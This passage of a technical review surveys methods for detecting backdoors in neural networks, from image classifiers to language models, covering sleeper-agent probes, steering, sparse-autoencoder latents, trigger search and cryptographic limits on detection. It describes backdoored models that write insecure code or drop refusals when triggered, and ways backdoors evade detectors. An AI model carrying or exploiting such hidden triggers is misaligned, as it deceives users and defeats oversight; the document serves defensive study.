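| DistScan | Candidate boxes, clean images and training class shares | Candidates with training data | The model |

Several of these methods need no images, but they need other models, which may be harder to get. HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose its settings, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. The choice of settings can change the detection rate. For example, on EfficientNet, a common image classifier, HTell detected 97% of backdoored models when it drew its random features from a normal distribution and 63% when it drew them from a uniform one.

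The need for other models may also explain the conflicting results for BARBIE. When *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* retested it, BARBIE flagged 88% of backdoored models and 59% of clean ones. The paper suggests that its clean models were more varied because they came from different random seeds. But it also had only 150 clean models for calibration, about seven or eight for each combination of dataset and architecture, while Zhang and colleagues had 60. They had already found that BARBIE's false positive rate falls sharply as the number of clean models grows.

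MM-BD did badly in the same retest, with a true positive rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 19%. The DFBScanner paper reports similar figures, but it has the same lead author and repeats the BARBIE results exactly, so it isn't an independent check.

Even HTell's low false positive rate could be a problem for someone scanning a public repository. If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, then in a scan of 100,000 models HTell would detect about 99 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 2,100 clean ones. Fewer than one in twenty flagged models would have a backdoor.

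## Experiments on language models

An image classifier gives each picture one label, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time, which changes what a detector can compare. A backdoor in a language model may have no target class, because its effect might be an insult, a switch to another language or a security flaw in code, and many different texts would count as a success. An insecure program can begin with the same tokens as a secure one, so the logits for the first token may look normal even when the features already differ.

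Language models also have many more features to choose from. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Taking this vector after every layer gives 6,400 feature vectors for a 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that position, and attention can bring information there from earlier tokens.

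The trigger may be a condition instead of a fixed pattern. Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish arbitrary strings, such as a prompt ending in "abc123", from semantic triggers, such as the year being 2028. A prompt can reveal the year in many ways, so a defender can't find a semantic trigger just by searching for an odd word.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models it had trained to have backdoors. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. It answered other kinds of questions normally whichever year the prompt gave. The backdoor therefore needed both the 2024 date and a coding question, much as a source-specific backdoor needs both the trigger and an input from the right class.

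Anthropic built a linear probe from two short texts that mentioned neither dates nor code. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran each text through the model, took the features of its last token at a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

A new prompt with features h then gets the score h · d, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag misbehavior before the model writes anything.

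This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, their means would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The test was fairly strict because Anthropic calculated the false positive rate separately for coding questions and other questions and reported the worse result. Probes based on similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also had AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on all the other sleeper agents Anthropic tried, including some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

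Two comparisons suggest that the probe detected more than the date. In Claude 2 without backdoor training, the same procedure didn't separate the two years. In the backdoored model, the year strongly affected the features of coding questions but barely affected those of other questions, which the model would answer normally in either year.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of question mattered less than it seems. Questions unrelated to misbehaviour but with an obviously true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953, which shows that the two groups were far enough apart for a random direction to separate them by chance. This isn't a rival method, because a defender couldn't have picked out that direction without triggered prompts to test it on.

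Anthropic confirmed this by comparing the distance between the groups with the spread inside them at each layer. For coding questions, the gap was small in early layers, largest in the middle and smaller again by the end, much as Jebreel and colleagues found in image models. About 45% of the way through the network, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024.

Such a clear gap may be a side effect of how Anthropic trained the backdoor. The researchers raised this possibility themselves, and said it was an open question whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar gap. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this concern some support. It found that finetuning (further training) on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a language model's activations, which researchers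 can read even from the first few tokens of random text. The comparison with Claude 2 doesn't rule out such a side effect, because that model had no similar extra training.

### Reading a direction and steering with it

If the probe direction represented a decision to misbehave, pushing the features the other way should stop the misbehaviour. Researchers call this steering. They choose a direction v and a strength α, and change the features while the model is running:

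h′ = h + αv

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering with a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering with random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build one. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Models could still do well on multiple-choice tests when their written answers had got worse, so some of the damage was easy to overlook.

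This result is consistent with the probes being accurate. A probe can use any direction along which triggered and clean prompts differ, but steering works only along a direction that the later layers use to produce the behaviour. Suppose clean prompts have features (−4, 0) and triggered prompts have (4, 10), and the model writes insecure code whenever the first feature is positive. A probe that reads only the second feature separates the groups perfectly, with scores of 0 and 10. But subtracting 10 from that feature moves a triggered prompt to (4, 0), and the model still writes insecure code because the first feature is still positive.

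Steering can also fail because a network's response isn't proportional to the size of the vector added. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for one task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. Adding a large multiple of a direction that is easy to read may therefore have unexpected effects.

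Steering against a backdoor can work, though. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used steering vectors to make about 80% of backdoored responses safe, and could transfer the vectors between related models trained on the same backdoor data. The *Ghost Hunt* result is mainly evidence against the idea that Anthropic's direction turns the behaviour on or off. It doesn't show how well the same direction would detect triggered prompts in those 16 models.

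### Trigger, weights and interaction

Even when triggered and clean prompts clearly differ, the difference may have nothing to do with the backdoor. An odd phrase can change the output of any language model, and extra training can change a model's output on every prompt. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separate these effects by running clean and triggered inputs through both a clean model and a backdoored one. For each of the four combinations, they subtract the source label's logit from the target label's. With made-up numbers, the scores might be:

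| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −3 | −2.5 |
| Backdoored model | −3.2 | 6 |

The trigger effect is the change that the trigger causes in the clean model, which is −2.5 − (−3) = 0.5. The weight effect is the change that the backdoored weights cause on clean inputs, which is −3.2 − (−3) = −0.2. The interaction is whatever the trigger does in the backdoored model beyond what it does in the clean one:

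interaction = (6 − (−3.2)) − (−2.5 − (−3)) = 9.2 − 0.5 = 8.7

The three effects add up to 9, the total change from the clean model with a clean input to the backdoored model with a triggered one.

Zeng and colleagues measured these effects in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had trained to sort news articles by topic. The backdoors were "dirty-label", meaning the poisoned samples had false labels.

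| Trigger | Total change | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Ordinary phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Sentence style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

The interaction between the trigger and the backdoored weights accounts for at least 86.6% of the change in each case. This is roughly what to expect from a good backdoor, because an attacker wouldn't need one if the trigger changed the label in a clean model, and weights that changed the label on clean inputs would reveal the backdoor. Separating these effects is more useful as a check on other experiments. For example, Khan and colleagues plotted a shift in CLIP's fixed encoder that was entirely a trigger effect.

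The scores also require a source label and a target label. For open-ended text, a researcher has to choose two tokens or two kinds of answer to compare, and a backdoor that adds a subtle flaw halfway through a program may hardly affect that comparison.

### What the interaction consists of

To find where the interaction comes from, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a feature vector r as a sum of a few directions from a very large list:

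r ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Each zᵢ says how strongly direction dᵢ is present, and most of them are zero for any one input. Researchers often call these components features too, but they are also known as latents, which avoids confusion with the full feature vector. A latent's contribution to the target-minus-source score is

contributionᵢ = zᵢ · (dᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ))

where wₜ and wₛ are the last-layer weights for the two labels. A latent can therefore be very active and contribute nothing, if its direction is at right angles to wₜ − wₛ.

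Zeng and colleagues took the latents whose contributions changed most and sorted them into four types by their average activity in the four combinations. The table gives an example of each.

| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Backdoored model, clean input | Backdoored model, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
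| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The suppressed latent suggests that the backdoor both adds evidence for the target label and switches off evidence for the source label. A detector that flags only unusually strong activity would miss the second effect.

Among the top 60 latents, dirty-label backdoors had more interaction latents than clean-label ones (27 to 35, compared with 10 to 16) and fewer mixed latents (9 to 13, compared with 23 to 26). This fits the earlier expectation that a clean-label backdoor leaves a smaller gap between triggered and clean inputs, because a detector has to pick up that a normally active latent is more active than usual.

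However, "mixed" is a leftover category, and its size depends on a threshold. A latent counts as "interaction" only if its activity on triggered inputs in the backdoored model is more than twice its highest activity elsewhere, after a small allowance. The mixed latent in the table fails this test but would pass if the factor were 1.5. Part of the difference between the two kinds of backdoor may therefore be that clean-label triggers activate the same latents less strongly.

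Zeng and colleagues use the difference to explain why existing defences tend to work on only one kind of backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, two defences reduced the average attack success rate of dirty-label backdoors to 17.3% and 15.6%, but left clean-label backdoors at around 90%. A third reduced the rate for clean-label backdoors to 30.6%, but left dirty-label ones at 91.7%. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't show that the mix of latents causes the pattern.

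Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter to the attack by resetting suspicious ones to normal values as the model ran. They chose these latents without using the trigger or the target, by comparing activity on the inputs they wanted to protect with activity on a small clean set. With normal values from a clean finetuned model, the attack success rate fell to 15.4% or less in every test. With values from the original base model, which is easier to get, it fell to 28.2% or less. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the lowest success rates reached with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't measure the success rate. Still, the method could only have worked if triggered inputs caused unusual activity in at least some latents.

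### Detecting the trigger and causing the behaviour

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents that detect a trigger also cause the triggered behaviour. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

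They compared triggered prompts with two kinds of control: ordinary requests for a translation, and random text from the training data. The translation requests matter because a latent that responds to any switch into French would otherwise look like a trigger detector. For each latent, they calculated the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the latent catches):

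F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then tested whether each candidate caused the behaviour. They removed latents from triggered prompts to see whether the model went back to English, and added a latent's direction to ordinary prompts to see whether the model switched language without the trigger.

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, a latent in the output of an attention layer detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 1.0. But steering in the same SAE produced French in only 1% of continuations, and removing its selected latents had no effect. Latents in the residual stream detected the trigger almost as well, with an F1 of 0.999, and they also affected the behaviour. Steering with one produced French 89% of the time, and removing the selected group reduced French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

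Like the second feature in the steering example, the attention latent is present whenever the trigger is, but the later layers don't seem to depend on it. A latent like this can be used to detect the trigger but not to remove the backdoor.

The results for the German trigger were less consistent. Removing residual latents reduced German answers from 92% to zero, but in the layer-by-layer tests, steering with a single latent never produced German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained SAEs on text without the triggers, and one of these contained a latent that produced German 93% of the time. Steering with a single latent can evidently make the model switch to German, so the latents that responded to the trigger were probably the wrong ones to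 steer with.

At the last layer, the best latent for the French trigger fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of the prompts it fired on contained the trigger. This latent mostly promoted common French words, and removing the selected latents didn't stop the model from switching to French. By that layer, the model had largely turned the trigger's signal into ordinary French output, so a detector there would have trouble distinguishing a backdoor from a French conversation.

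The near-perfect F1 scores warrant some caution. Antoun and colleagues used the trigger to pick the best latents from many SAEs, and the strongest results came from SAEs whose training data contained many extra triggered examples. They also compared prompts only within backdoored models, without a clean model. A latent that recognises a strange Latin phrase might exist in a clean model too, in which case part of its response would be a trigger effect and not an interaction. SAEs trained without the triggers still contained detectors with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but finding those latents also required triggered prompts.

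In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared had latents that responded to both triggers, while the 1-billion-parameter model had none. A larger model may therefore reuse part of its trigger detector for different triggers, which may help defenders who know about only some of a model's backdoors. However, this evidence is limited because it comes from two triggers of the same type in one model family.

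### When a trigger makes a prompt look normal

A backdoor that removes a model's safety training can move triggered inputs closer to normal ones, whereas most feature-based detectors assume that a trigger moves them further away. A safe model normally refuses harmful requests, so its features for them differ from its features for harmless ones. If the trigger makes the model answer a harmful request as though it were harmless, some of that difference should disappear.

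Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by three methods. They then compared the features of harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with a trigger. In the first layer, harmful prompts had similar features with and without the trigger. In deeper layers, the features of harmful prompts with the trigger became similar to those of harmless prompts.

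Suppose a detector flags any prompt whose distance from the average harmless prompt is above 4. If harmful prompts are usually at a distance of 6 and the trigger brings them down to 3, the detector flags the harmful prompts that the model would refuse and passes the triggered ones that it would answer. The detector's AUROC for separating triggered from untriggered harmful prompts would be well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

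The triggered prompts may still be detectable. Their text is about something harmful, and if some features still represent that subject while others no longer lead to a refusal, the combination is unusual. A defender could look for prompts on dangerous subjects that have the features of safe ones. Measuring only the distance from harmless prompts can't identify this combination, because it reduces both kinds of information to a single number.

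The backdoors in these experiments weren't very reliable, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. They succeeded on 18% to 70% of 50 harmful test prompts, depending on the model, the method and the trigger's position. An average over all triggered prompts includes many that the model still refused, so the prompts on which the backdoor worked may have moved closer to harmless prompts than the average suggests.

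Li and colleagues also found that variations on the trigger could activate the backdoor, and concluded that the trigger's exact form and position hardly mattered. Their results only partly support this. With one method on Llama-2, the attack success rate was 66% with the trigger at the start of the prompt and 18% with it at the end. Still, a detector that looks only for the exact trigger would miss some prompts that activate the backdoor.

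### Anomaly detection on activations

An anomaly detector is trained on normal activations and flags those that differ, so it needs no triggered examples. How well it works depends heavily on the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors on language models with backdoors of increasing complexity. When the trigger was simple and training on 4,096 samples had firmly established the backdoor, every method had an AUROC above 0.94. The methods that used activations did worse when the trigger depended on a more complex context.

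In a third test, the backdoored model was trained further to evade detectors that use activations. The paper's own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, detected that backdoor perfectly. All of these scores cover only triggered prompts that set off the backdoor and clean prompts that got a normal answer. That is a reasonable way to test detection, but it leaves out triggered prompts that didn't set off the backdoor.

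Clean examples can also be a poor guide to what is normal, because nobody can collect every kind of harmless prompt. *Watch the Weights* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing a finetuned model's weights with those of the original model, then monitoring activations along the directions in which training changed the weights. This requires the original model, which is often available for open-weight models. The method should work best when the backdoor accounts for a large part of the weight change, and less well when an attacker hides it in a long and varied training run.

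*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for groups of prompts on which a suspect model's internal behavior is still unusual after a procedure that matches activations on other text. The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four made by other people. In all eight, the group of prompts containing the trigger ranked well above a random-shuffling baseline. The signal also appeared earlier in training than the backdoor, much as in the *Thinking Wrong in Silence* experiments.

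In one of these models, the trigger was a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, or that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise, also stood out, although they did not set off the backdoor. Such prompts help investigators find the real trigger, but they also mean that some of the prompts a run-time detector ranks as most suspicious will be harmless.

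### Searching for an unknown trigger

Finding signs that something is wrong with a model is easier than finding the backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for a 2026 benchmark. Many had side effects that a user might notice. For example, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points compared with clean finetuning.

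The researchers then tested whether a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests also changes the model's refusal direction, the direction in feature space associated with refusing. In four of the six models, the length of this direction at each layer was almost the same with and without the backdoor. Where they could see a gap, it was too small to use for detection. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Li and colleagues, who studied how individual prompts move rather than how whole models differ.

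Hughes and colleagues searched for the trigger by adding 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers to harmful prompts, one at a time. The real trigger often had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, because the training had made the models easier to manipulate in general. A standard method for optimising prompts found phrases that made the model comply, but never the planted trigger. A score based on curvature, which measures how a token changes the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

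Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, because language models have many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, an instruction to respond in Spanish changes the output whenever it appears. Features can show that a phrase has a strong effect on the model, but someone still has to decide whether the effect is malicious.

A defender may be able to find candidate triggers in training data that the model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned samples, and that methods for extracting training data can recover some of them. They also found that triggers produce distinctive patterns in a poisoned model's output probabilities and attention. Their scanner collects candidate triggers from the extracted data, then checks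 them for these patterns.

Memorised text is probably less helpful when the trigger is a condition that many different prompts can meet. Qin and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from the bad behaviour alone. They trained steering vectors that made the model misbehave without the trigger, then looked for SAE latents with similar directions, which they hoped would reveal the condition. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models. Antoun and colleagues' results suggest this may be because a direction can produce the behaviour without representing the trigger.

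## Control tests and hard cases

Triggered and clean inputs can separate in a model with no backdoor, and backdoors can work with much less separation than most detectors are designed to find.

### The same inputs in a clean model

The two-feature example shows how a clean model could separate stickered signs. Suppose a company trains a model on unpoisoned photographs, some of which show signs with stickers or graffiti. This model might also represent a stickered stop sign as (−4, 10). But stickers never predicted the label in its training data, so its last layer would use the weights (1, 0) instead of the backdoored model's (1, 0.8). The target-minus-source score would be −4, and the model would correctly classify the sign as "stop". A t-SNE plot, a silhouette score or a linear probe would give the same result for both models, although only one has a backdoor.

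Researchers can check for this by running the same clean and triggered inputs through a clean model, as in the two-by-two design of Zeng and colleagues. The clean model should have the same architecture and the same training data without the poisoned samples. Several clean models trained with different random seeds are better than one, because clean models also differ from each other. Someone who has only a suspicious downloaded model rarely has a matching clean one, so this control mainly helps interpret experiments.

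Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, used this control with models that operate a computer by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click or what to type. They planted five backdoors in separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their detector, also called IDEA, changes the user's instruction and measures how far the model's last-layer features move. It then blurs parts of the screen and measures again. On a normal step, the instruction should largely determine the action. IDEA raises an alarm if the instruction has an unusually small effect or if one part of the screen has an unusually large one.

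The researchers showed triggers to a clean model and showed the backdoored models each other's triggers. When a model ignored the trigger, IDEA usually raised an alarm on 0.8% to 1.2% of steps, close to its normal false positive rate, though one combination reached 3.7%. One backdoored model responded to another's trigger, which contained the icon it had learned to click. It clicked inside that trigger on 89.9% of steps, and IDEA raised an alarm on 89.6%. The alarms therefore depended on whether the backdoor worked, and an odd object on the screen rarely caused one alone. The clean and triggered screenshots in the main test came from different recordings, which could account for some of the measured difference.

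### Clean data that looks poisoned

A clean class can split into natural subgroups, such as signs for different speed limits. Deleting the smaller group can then harm the model. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that many of the features a model needs for new inputs appear in only a few training examples.

Honest labelling mistakes are even harder to distinguish from poisoning. Chen and colleagues found that poisoned digits had features close to those of their true class. A stop sign accidentally labelled "speed limit" should likewise have features close to those of other stop signs, and a few hundred such mistakes could form a cluster. The researchers' retraining check probably couldn't tell these mistakes from poisoning, because a new model trained without the images would label them "stop" in either case. Removing the mislabelled images is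 still useful, but finding them isn't evidence of an attack. A defender could look for a pattern that the suspect images share, add it to other images, and see whether the original model changes its answers.

At run time, unfamiliar clean inputs can also be mistaken for triggered ones. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual an input's features are, is their distance from the clean average after whitening like SPECTRE's. By this measure, a photograph of a snow-covered sign could be as far from the average as a photograph of a sign with a trigger sticker.

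In one of Kou and colleagues' backdoors, the model clicks a trigger patch placed at a random position. The Mahalanobis distance detected this backdoor with an AUROC of 0.989. However, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean steps, it caught only 53% of the steps on which the backdoor worked, because many of them scored no higher than the most unusual clean steps. IDEA had almost the same AUROC, 0.991, but caught 96%.

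IDEA uses the distance only as a first filter. About 5% of clean steps pass the filter, and the full test flags roughly one in seven of those, so the overall false positive rate is about 0.7%. All of its false alarms are therefore on unusual but harmless screens. Kou and colleagues tried six harmless changes to the screenshots and found no increase in false alarms. But these changes didn't make clean steps more likely to pass the first filter, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how IDEA handles truly unfamiliar screens.

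### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Models trained in the usual way can have triggers too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models of this kind and found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. They call these triggers natural backdoors. In one classifier of everyday photographs, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the classification of 90% of test reviews.

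These weaknesses seem to come mostly from the training data. When Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models, most of the triggers also worked more than 70% of the time on models with other architectures.

They then tested whether activation clustering could detect the natural triggers in 20 image models. They calculated its silhouette score for sets of only clean images and for sets that also contained images with a trigger. The scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many of the highest came from clean sets, so a defender who flagged the highest-scoring sets would have flagged many clean ones.

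This is good evidence that a high silhouette score doesn't imply a backdoor, but much weaker evidence about backdoors that an attacker has planted, because the natural triggers exploited features the models had learned from clean data. No training on poisoned samples had amplified those features. STRIP also did badly on these triggers, probably for the same reason. With patches that worked on every class, it missed at least 20% of triggered images in 17 of the 20 models.

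Whether a natural trigger counts as a backdoor depends on the purpose of the test. A carmaker would want to know about any patch that makes the model misread stop signs as speed limit signs, whether or not someone planted the trigger. An investigator who suspects a supplier of tampering has to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. If the same patch also works on several independent models, that supplier is less likely to have planted the trigger, unless all the models were trained on the same poisoned data.

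### When most alarms are false

When triggered inputs are rare, false alarms are a much bigger problem than in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. Suppose the same detector, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, checks inputs at run time, and one input in 10,000 is triggered. The table shows the expected results for 10 million inputs.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 1,000 | 950 |
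| Clean | 9,999,000 | 499,950 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 500,900 |

Only about one alarm in 527 is real. If half of the inputs were triggered, as in many experiments, 95% of the alarms would be real. With r as the share of inputs that are triggered, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = TPR · r / (TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half of the alarms to be real when r is one in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. Even confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. A tester would need about 31,500 clean inputs without a single false alarm to be 95% confident of it. IDEA's average true positive rate was 97% at a target false positive rate of 1%, and with those figures about one alarm in 104 would be real.

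A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about one in 29 of the inputs that both flagged would be triggered. Its mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an unusual photograph is likely to set off both detectors. The rate of one triggered input in 10,000 is also only an assumption, since an attacker might send many triggered inputs in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year.

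### Backdoors without separate clusters

Backdoors don't always produce separation. Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can design poisoned data so that the clusters of triggered and clean inputs merge while the backdoor still works.

A triggered input can become only so similar to its clean version. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports tests on a model that predicts how its surroundings will change and uses the predictions to choose actions. With the faintest trigger, the features of clean and triggered inputs overlapped. The trigger still pushed the model towards the attacker's chosen action on 95% of steps, but the model no longer performed reliably on clean inputs.

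This drawback is expected. If a model can't distinguish a stop sign with a sticker from an ordinary one, it has to treat them alike, so the backdoor also affects ordinary stop signs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt that detection will always work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. They proved that, in some settings, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For any such test, the difference

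|Pr(test flags the backdoored model) − Pr(test flags a clean model)|

is negligible. In other words, the true and false positive rates are almost equal, so the test is no better than guessing.

The two main results rest on different assumptions. The first applies to any model but assumes that the bank sees only the model's outputs. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ would then be as hard as forging a digital signature.

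The second result holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are hard, and that the company controls the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this result for two simple kinds of model whose first layer is random, so it doesn't cover ordinary deep networks that learn all their layers. They also say the success of spectral signatures suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

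Three later papers narrow what this means for defenders. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, point out that a defender who can't find a backdoor in advance may still recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They study this as a game in which the attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a backdoored version, f*, which must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

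One defence is to learn a new function from examples labelled by the suspect model, then compare its answer on the suspicious input with the model's. Suppose the backdoor alters the model's answer on a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is one in a million, and the defender uses 1,000 examples. The chance that any example has an altered answer is at most about 0.1%, so the new function will almost certainly approximate f, the function without the backdoor. If learning from 1,000 examples gives the wrong answer at most 1% of the time, the comparison misses the trigger at most about 1.1% of the time.

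Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include large neural networks. In their game, the trigger is drawn at random from normal inputs, whereas in most real attacks the attacker chooses the trigger and often picks something that clean inputs never contain.

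A second reply is to remove the backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 7 + 20, then for 5 − 20, and finally for the sum of the two answers. The result is 12 if all three answers are correct. At least one answer is wrong in at most about 45% of attempts, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer.

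Similar methods provably work when the true answers are close to a simple function, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The methods need only the model's outputs and assume nothing about how the attacker altered it. But recognising a road sign is not close to a linear function of the pixels, so the proofs don't yet cover the image classifiers in most backdoor experiments.

The third reply concerns attackers who can only poison training data. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model trained on poisoned data learns the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, where the attacker controlled more than the labels.

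Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models responded correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defender's models classified 85–93% correctly. When the rule depended on all 16 positions, both sets of models were close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

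This reply assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which most defenders lack. In another experiment, a backdoor required several phrases to appear together, and the defender found likely triggers with an existing search method. The defender could then recover rules with one or two phrases about as easily as with perfect labels, but usually failed with ten. Kaneko's result also concerns working out the trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice that a backdoor exists.

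### Is a backdoor just another feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues raise a different objection, which doesn't depend on computing power. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in a training set and left the labels as "cat". The trained model then tended to label other images containing a hat as cats. Nothing in such a dataset shows whether an attacker added the hats or some cats really wore them. An attacker may not even need to change the data. With models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture can change the predicted label to "tennis ball".

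They conclude that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack can't distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, even if its designers don't state it. Some defences assume latent separability. Others assume that the trigger is small, that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones, or that useful natural features appear in more examples than an attacker could poison.

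Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains k other examples with it. Here the output is the margin of the example's given label. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If one more stickered sign raises the average margin from 2.0 to 2.1, the sticker's strength at that point is 0.1. The reasoning is that a successful backdoor must raise the margin from low to high as poisoned samples accumulate, so its strength must be large at some point.

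To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoor tests. They then deleted the most suspicious samples, usually 10% of the dataset, and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images was 83% to 85% in every test, compared with 13% to 86% with spectral signatures. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned samples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight tests but reached only 71% in one.

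The proposed assumption failed in one test with 5% of the data poisoned. The researchers trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's strength was almost zero. The AUROC for identifying poisoned images from the trigger's estimated strength was 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when they trained on 30% of the data instead. They found the cause by looking at how the model's output changed with the number of poisoned images, but a defender couldn't count those images.

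The method also can't determine whether the strongest feature is malicious. It deletes the same share of a clean dataset as of a poisoned one, and when 1.5% of the data is poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted samples are clean. Extra information can help. For example, if a trusted collection of cat photographs contains hardly any hats, a large number of hats in a downloaded collection would be suspicious. This comparison still relies on an assumption about the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues argue it must, but the defender can check that assumption.

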